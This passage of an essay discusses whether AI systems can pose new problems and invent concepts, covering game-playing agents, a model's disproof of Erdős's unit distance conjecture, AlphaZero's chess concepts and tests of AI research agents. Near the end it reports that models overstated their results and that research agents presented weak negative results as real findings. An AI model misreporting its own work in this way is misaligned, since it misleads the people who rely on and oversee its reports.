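| Agent trained across many 3D games | How to see, move and follow instructions there | Extensive training across games | Movement and other common skills |
| Reinforcement learner trained on one game | Which actions lead to reward in that game | Usually millions or billions of steps | Usually very little |

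The figure for reinforcement learners comes from Ying and colleagues, but the best ones need much less play. EfficientZero, which Weirui Ye and colleagues described in 2021, beat a human tester's score on about half of 26 Atari games after the equivalent of two hours of practice on each. It learned to predict the results of its actions and used those predictions to plan. So learning by trial and error doesn't always require the enormous amounts of play that Double DQN needed. But EfficientZero learned every game from scratch, whereas a person who has played one platform game already knows a lot about the next.

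The abilities of AdA and EMPA, the two programs built to learn new games quickly, carried over more, but only to games made from the same kinds of parts as those their designers had in mind. Language models have a much wider range because they can draw on training text about almost anything, but this also makes their results on famous games hard to interpret. A model that finishes Portal may have inferred how the game's space behaves, recalled the solutions, or both. Fable 5's trouble in the fan-made Pokémon game suggests that the difference between inferring and recalling can be large.

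Current models still seem to struggle most when they have to build a map of an unfamiliar place from pictures. Fable 5 could follow the story and manage the battles in one game but got lost in a town it had already visited, and Astra did well in World of Warcraft without having to interpret images. People rarely think of navigating by sight as separate from the rest of playing, because seeing where they are takes them so little effort. A model that plays well from a text description but not from pictures has learned much of the game, but it would still lose to many children if it had to play from the screen.

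## Whether machines can pose new problems and invent concepts

In all these games, a designer had already decided what counts as winning. The most ambitious way to redesign a problem space is to ask a question nobody has asked, or to invent a concept that makes new questions possible.

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished between creativity that explores a "conceptual space" and creativity that transforms one. A conceptual space is her term for any structured way of thinking, such as a style of music or a branch of mathematics. People explore a space when they find new things that its rules allow, as a composer does by writing another fugue. They transform it when they change a rule, which makes previously impossible ideas possible. In the nineteenth century, for example, mathematicians found new geometries by dropping Euclid's assumption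 about parallel lines. Boden also described a third kind of creativity, which combines familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways.

A program could easily change the rules of number scrabble at random and produce thousands of new games, but nearly all of them would be dull. Boden therefore required a creative idea to be valuable as well as new and surprising, and value is usually much harder to check than novelty. The best evidence comes from mathematics, because people can check proofs exactly and AI has recently solved many open problems there.

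### The unit distance problem

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI gave this question and other Erdős problems to an unreleased general-purpose reasoning model. It had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or added software to search through proof strategies. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof.

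Placing the points in a row gives n − 1 pairs one unit apart, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better with a finer grid. On a grid of whole-number points, 16 points lie at a distance of √65 from any given point, because 65 is both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². If the grid is shrunk so that this distance becomes one unit, each point well inside it has 16 neighbours one unit away instead of four.

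The 16 neighbours come from the prime factors of 65. Mathematicians can treat the point (a, b) as the Gaussian integer a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Then 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Since 65 = 5 × 13, multiplying a factor of 5 by a factor of 13 gives a point at distance √65 from the origin, such as (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i. There are four ways to choose the factors, and quarter turns of the four results give 16 points.

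Adding another suitable prime doubles the number of neighbours. But the next one, 17, also makes the squared distance 17 times as large, so the grid has to grow. Later primes are larger, so each doubling requires more additional points than the last. The total is about n<sup>1 + C/log log n</sup> pairs for some constant C, and the extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that it would shrink towards zero for any arrangement.

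The model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system instead. In outline, its construction works like this:

1. Replace the Gaussian integers with larger systems of the same general kind, which come from number fields. A field's degree is how many ordinary fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers. The field behind the Gaussian integers has degree 2, for a and b.
2. Choose fields of degree 2f in which each chosen prime splits into f pairs of factors instead of one. The number of ways to pick factors then grows exponentially with f, and many of these choices lead to numbers of size exactly 1.
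3. Treat the numbers in such a field that share a fixed denominator as a grid in 2f dimensions. Take the part of the grid inside a bounded region and project it onto a plane. Points that differ by one of the numbers of size 1 end up exactly one unit apart.
4. Let f grow without limit.

Each increase in f multiplies the number of points by one roughly fixed amount and the number of neighbours per point by another. To see why the method works, suppose, with invented figures, that the points multiply by 1,000 and the neighbours by 2. Then there are N = 1,000<sup>f</sup> points with 2<sup>f</sup> neighbours each. Since 2<sup>f</sup> is about N<sup>0.1</sup> however large f becomes, the extra part of the exponent, here 0.1, no longer shrinks. The real gain is smaller. OpenAI reports that the mathematician Will Sawin has shown that the exponent can be 1.014.

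### Which ideas were new

Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, simplified the proof and traced its main ideas:

| Idea | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Describing the grid with Gaussian integers | A standard way of reading Erdős's own construction |
| Using the factors of small primes to get many numbers of size 1 | Close to a method that number theorists had used for another purpose |
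| An endless sequence of fields whose grids don't become too sparse | Work by Golod and Shafarevich in the 1960s, which others had since applied to codes and sphere packing |
| Letting the degree grow in order to place points in a plane | New in this proof |

Sawin, one of the paper's authors, explains why people could easily have given up on this route. The natural generalisation is to fix one number field and take larger and larger grids. Every field then gives the same result as Erdős's, so nothing suggests that the choice of field matters. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using a family of fields, but kept their degree bounded because growing degrees are so hard to reason about. The model's written reasoning includes the point that the best arrangements might need an enormous degree, followed by the idea that this could be a source of counterexamples as well as a nuisance.

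In Boden's terms, the proof is mostly combinational and exploratory. It drops an assumption about how to use number fields in this problem by letting the degree grow, much as models sometimes revise their description of a game, but it adds no new concept to mathematics. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Arul Shankar, another author of the companion paper, wrote that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". These statements are compatible, because an ingenious idea can be a new use of a familiar concept.

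Other mathematicians disagreed about how hard the discovery was. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks a group with the right expertise would have found the counterexample in about the time they spent studying the AI's, but nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. Thomas Bloom points out that a person would have needed to take the problem seriously, try to disprove something Erdős believed, persist with number fields and know the relevant theory. Few people met all four conditions. Still, Noga Alon believes every mathematician in the field had thought about the problem, so it did not stay unsolved because people had neglected it.

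Timothy Gowers suggests a way to make such judgements more exact. He considers the shortest sequence of hints that would let an expert reconstruct a proof. If the sequence is k bits long and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly 2<sup>k</sup> + t, since an expert without hints could try every sequence. There are about a thousand sequences of 10 bits and a trillion of 40 bits. For the unit distance problem, the hints would include looking for a counterexample and trying fields of increasing degree. Gowers guesses that the sequence would be fairly short, and shorter than the one for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated proof about a related problem.

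Gowers imagines that experts share a book of common hints, each with a short code. A concept that nobody has invented can't be in the book, so the hints would have to describe it in full, which takes longer. This makes inventing concepts harder for both people and machines, and helps explain why both try known ideas first.

Bloom says the new construction shows that number theory has more to offer this kind of geometry than people suspected, although it provides no powerful new geometric tools. Soon afterwards, *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026) disproved another well-known conjecture, roughly that a set of numbers cannot have both few different sums and few different products. That paper cites Alon and colleagues' paper, so the AI's idea probably helped.

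### Counterexamples and proofs

Gowers was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture instead of proving it. A machine might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea. In August, Gowers (2026) noted in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that AI had solved nearly all the most famous problems on its record so far by finding counterexamples.

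Later results don't support the idea that AI mainly finds counterexamples. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The AI results included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found in November by working with internal Claude models.

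A separate count gives almost the same share. On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 78 of the results, or 21%, as counterexamples.

Gowers points out that the share depends partly on definitions. For example, Ivan Vinogradov proved that every large enough odd number is a sum of three primes. Logically, this is a counterexample to the claim that there are infinitely many exceptions, but everyone would call it a theorem. Such cases would have to be very common to account for figures as low as a fifth.

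A general proof can also rely on known concepts, so a low share of counterexamples doesn't show how inventive AI is. One of OpenAI's October papers proved that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced, has no zeros in a large region where nobody had been able to rule them out. Leech and colleagues say the proof includes a new sieve, a tool for filtering numbers, but that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

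Roman Sauer found that two of OpenAI's solutions use his favourite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he calls the solutions "deeply creative" and says the two problems could hardly be further apart. He also mentions the common saying that mathematicians keep reusing the same few tricks. Reusing a trick is therefore a poor reason to deny that a machine is creative, unless we also deny that most mathematicians are.

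Some of the October results abandon an approach that people had long considered natural. One concerns whether any algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. They hoped to extend the result to fractions by defining the whole numbers inside the fractions in a particular way, but nobody managed to do so. According to Leech and colleagues, the model's proof does not need such a definition.

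### Who asks the questions

People had already written about every problem in djbinder's ranking, so the count measures AI's ability to answer questions rather than pose them. OpenAI produced its October papers in a similar way, by having a model attempt about 4,000 open problems. Daniel Litt contrasts this approach with that of mathematicians, who usually choose a few questions out of curiosity and try to understand them deeply.

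A solver has to pose smaller questions to answer a larger one. To disprove Erdős's conjecture, the model had to pose, without being told to, the question of whether a sequence of fields with the right properties existed. This is posing a problem in a modest sense. But the model could judge the question by whether it helped with the original one, while a mathematician choosing a new direction for an area of research has no such guide.

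Concepts can matter more than proofs. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, "Not theorems, by themselves." Bessis says the theorem he considers his second best takes only a few pages to prove once the preliminaries are right. Counting solved problems would largely overlook the work of getting those preliminaries right.

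There is less evidence on whether machines can pose new problems and invent concepts. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, reports that research agents explored a narrower range of questions than people do. Gowers, however, guessed in May that AI would soon become very good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the "clever new ideas" in OpenAI's 372 papers could do many new things with them. If so, some of those ideas may lead to new concepts, but it is too early to know which.

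### Concepts from AlphaZero

Machines that never pose a problem can still form concepts that people don't have. The best evidence comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) searched AlphaZero's network for new chess concepts.

The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if it could help a weaker network improve and seemed more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. They then showed positions illustrating these concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves, to four top grandmasters. All four got better at solving such positions.

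The study had only four players, and some of their improvement could have come from practice. But it is good evidence that a machine's skill can include ideas that experts lack and can learn. These concepts were all about playing a game with fixed rules, so in Boden's terms AlphaZero explored chess without transforming it. AlphaZero also could not explain what it had found, so the researchers had to identify the concepts and decide which were worth teaching.

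### Inventing methods in AI research

Results are less favourable in AI research itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) reports a test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better, although neither fully solved the task. They already knew about the human method, so their results don't show whether newer models are better at inventing one.

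In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing for experiments and full internet access. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the researchers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like those the researchers had taken, and one paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality, the highest mark either received for its content, so a shortage of ideas was not their main weakness. But they ruled out these ideas using small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious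 aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

A second test on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, produced nearly all the same failures. But the study covers only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The models came out before GPT-6 Astra, so newer ones may do better. People supplied both questions, so the study tests how agents pursue an open-ended question, but not whether they can think of one worth pursuing.

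### Making open-ended work checkable

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Rishi Bommasani and two researchers who worked on that study, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, describe a general pattern of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still expect AI to keep improving quickly.

Kirgis and colleagues explain why tests can hide this gap. An automatic test needs a fixed measure of success, so somebody has to decide in advance what counts as a good result. But much of the work in open-ended research is choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question and recognising when to start again. The gap would also fit the claim that reasoning models do best where companies can mark their answers exactly.

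People can, however, turn some open-ended work into tasks that a computer can check. Checking a difficult proof used to depend entirely on expert readers. Now 42% of OpenAI's October results come with a complete proof that the software Lean can check. Researchers could try something similar with concepts, for example by measuring how much a new definition shortens other proofs. A definition that takes 50 lines and saves ten lines in each of 100 proofs would save 950 lines overall. A company could train a model to propose definitions that score well on this measure.

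Such a measure would miss concepts whose value takes a long time to appear. Golod and Shafarevich's work proved useful in plane geometry about six decades later, and no company can wait that long to reward a model. A model might also learn to produce definitions that shorten many unimportant proofs. Somebody would still have to decide which proofs matter, which is part of posing the problem.

The two studies of AI research also suggest that better checks may not be enough. Epoch AI's task had a numerical measure of success, and both models still did badly. Other AI systems regularly reviewed the work of Kirgis and colleagues' agents and raised many of the problems that the human graders later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and did not rethink their research. Companies could train models to respond better to feedback, and if that worked, it would count against the view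 that the gap is fundamental.

### A person or a civilisation

Most people, including most scientists, never transform a field. If a machine has to invent something like non-Euclidean geometry to count as creative, nearly everyone fails the same test. Number theory, like chess, was developed by many people over generations.

To judge whether a machine can do what a person can, we should compare it with a person who has a similar education and enough time. By that standard, the unit distance proof is an extraordinary achievement, and Gowers says he would have recommended it to a leading journal without hesitation. Machines that carried on science without people would have to choose problems and develop concepts as well as solve problems, so they should be compared with a whole civilisation. They have already done remarkably well at solving problems, but they learned from what that civilisation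 had written.

Boden makes a related distinction between ideas that are new to the person who has them and ideas that are new in history. Someone who has never seen the magic square and thinks of using it for number scrabble is creative in the first sense, even though Simon had the same idea decades ago. With language models, historical novelty is often easier to establish. If a model suggests the magic square, the idea may come from its training data, but no training data could have included a solution to the unit distance problem before one existed.

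The next ARC test will face this difficulty. In September, ARC Prize wrote that it was exploring how to evaluate "open-ended innovation" and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make better AI systems. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4 will target the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones, and that ARC Prize hopes to launch it in the first quarter of 2027.

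ARC Prize defines AGI by what a person can learn, so it makes sense for it to compare machines with people. If it again tests members of the public in short sessions, the tasks will have to require inventions that an ordinary person can make in an hour or so. These would be new to the player but probably not new in history, and the designers would have to make sure that no model's training data described anything similar. They would also need a way to score good ideas they had not thought of, because otherwise players will again be looking for something a designer has already found.

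Asking models for questions instead of answers would test the missing ability more directly. Researchers could have models and mathematicians propose problems and definitions in the same area under the same conditions, remove the names, and ask other experts which they would choose to work on. A few years later, the researchers could check which proposals had led to further work. The comparison with mathematicians is necessary because many of their proposals would probably lead nowhere too.
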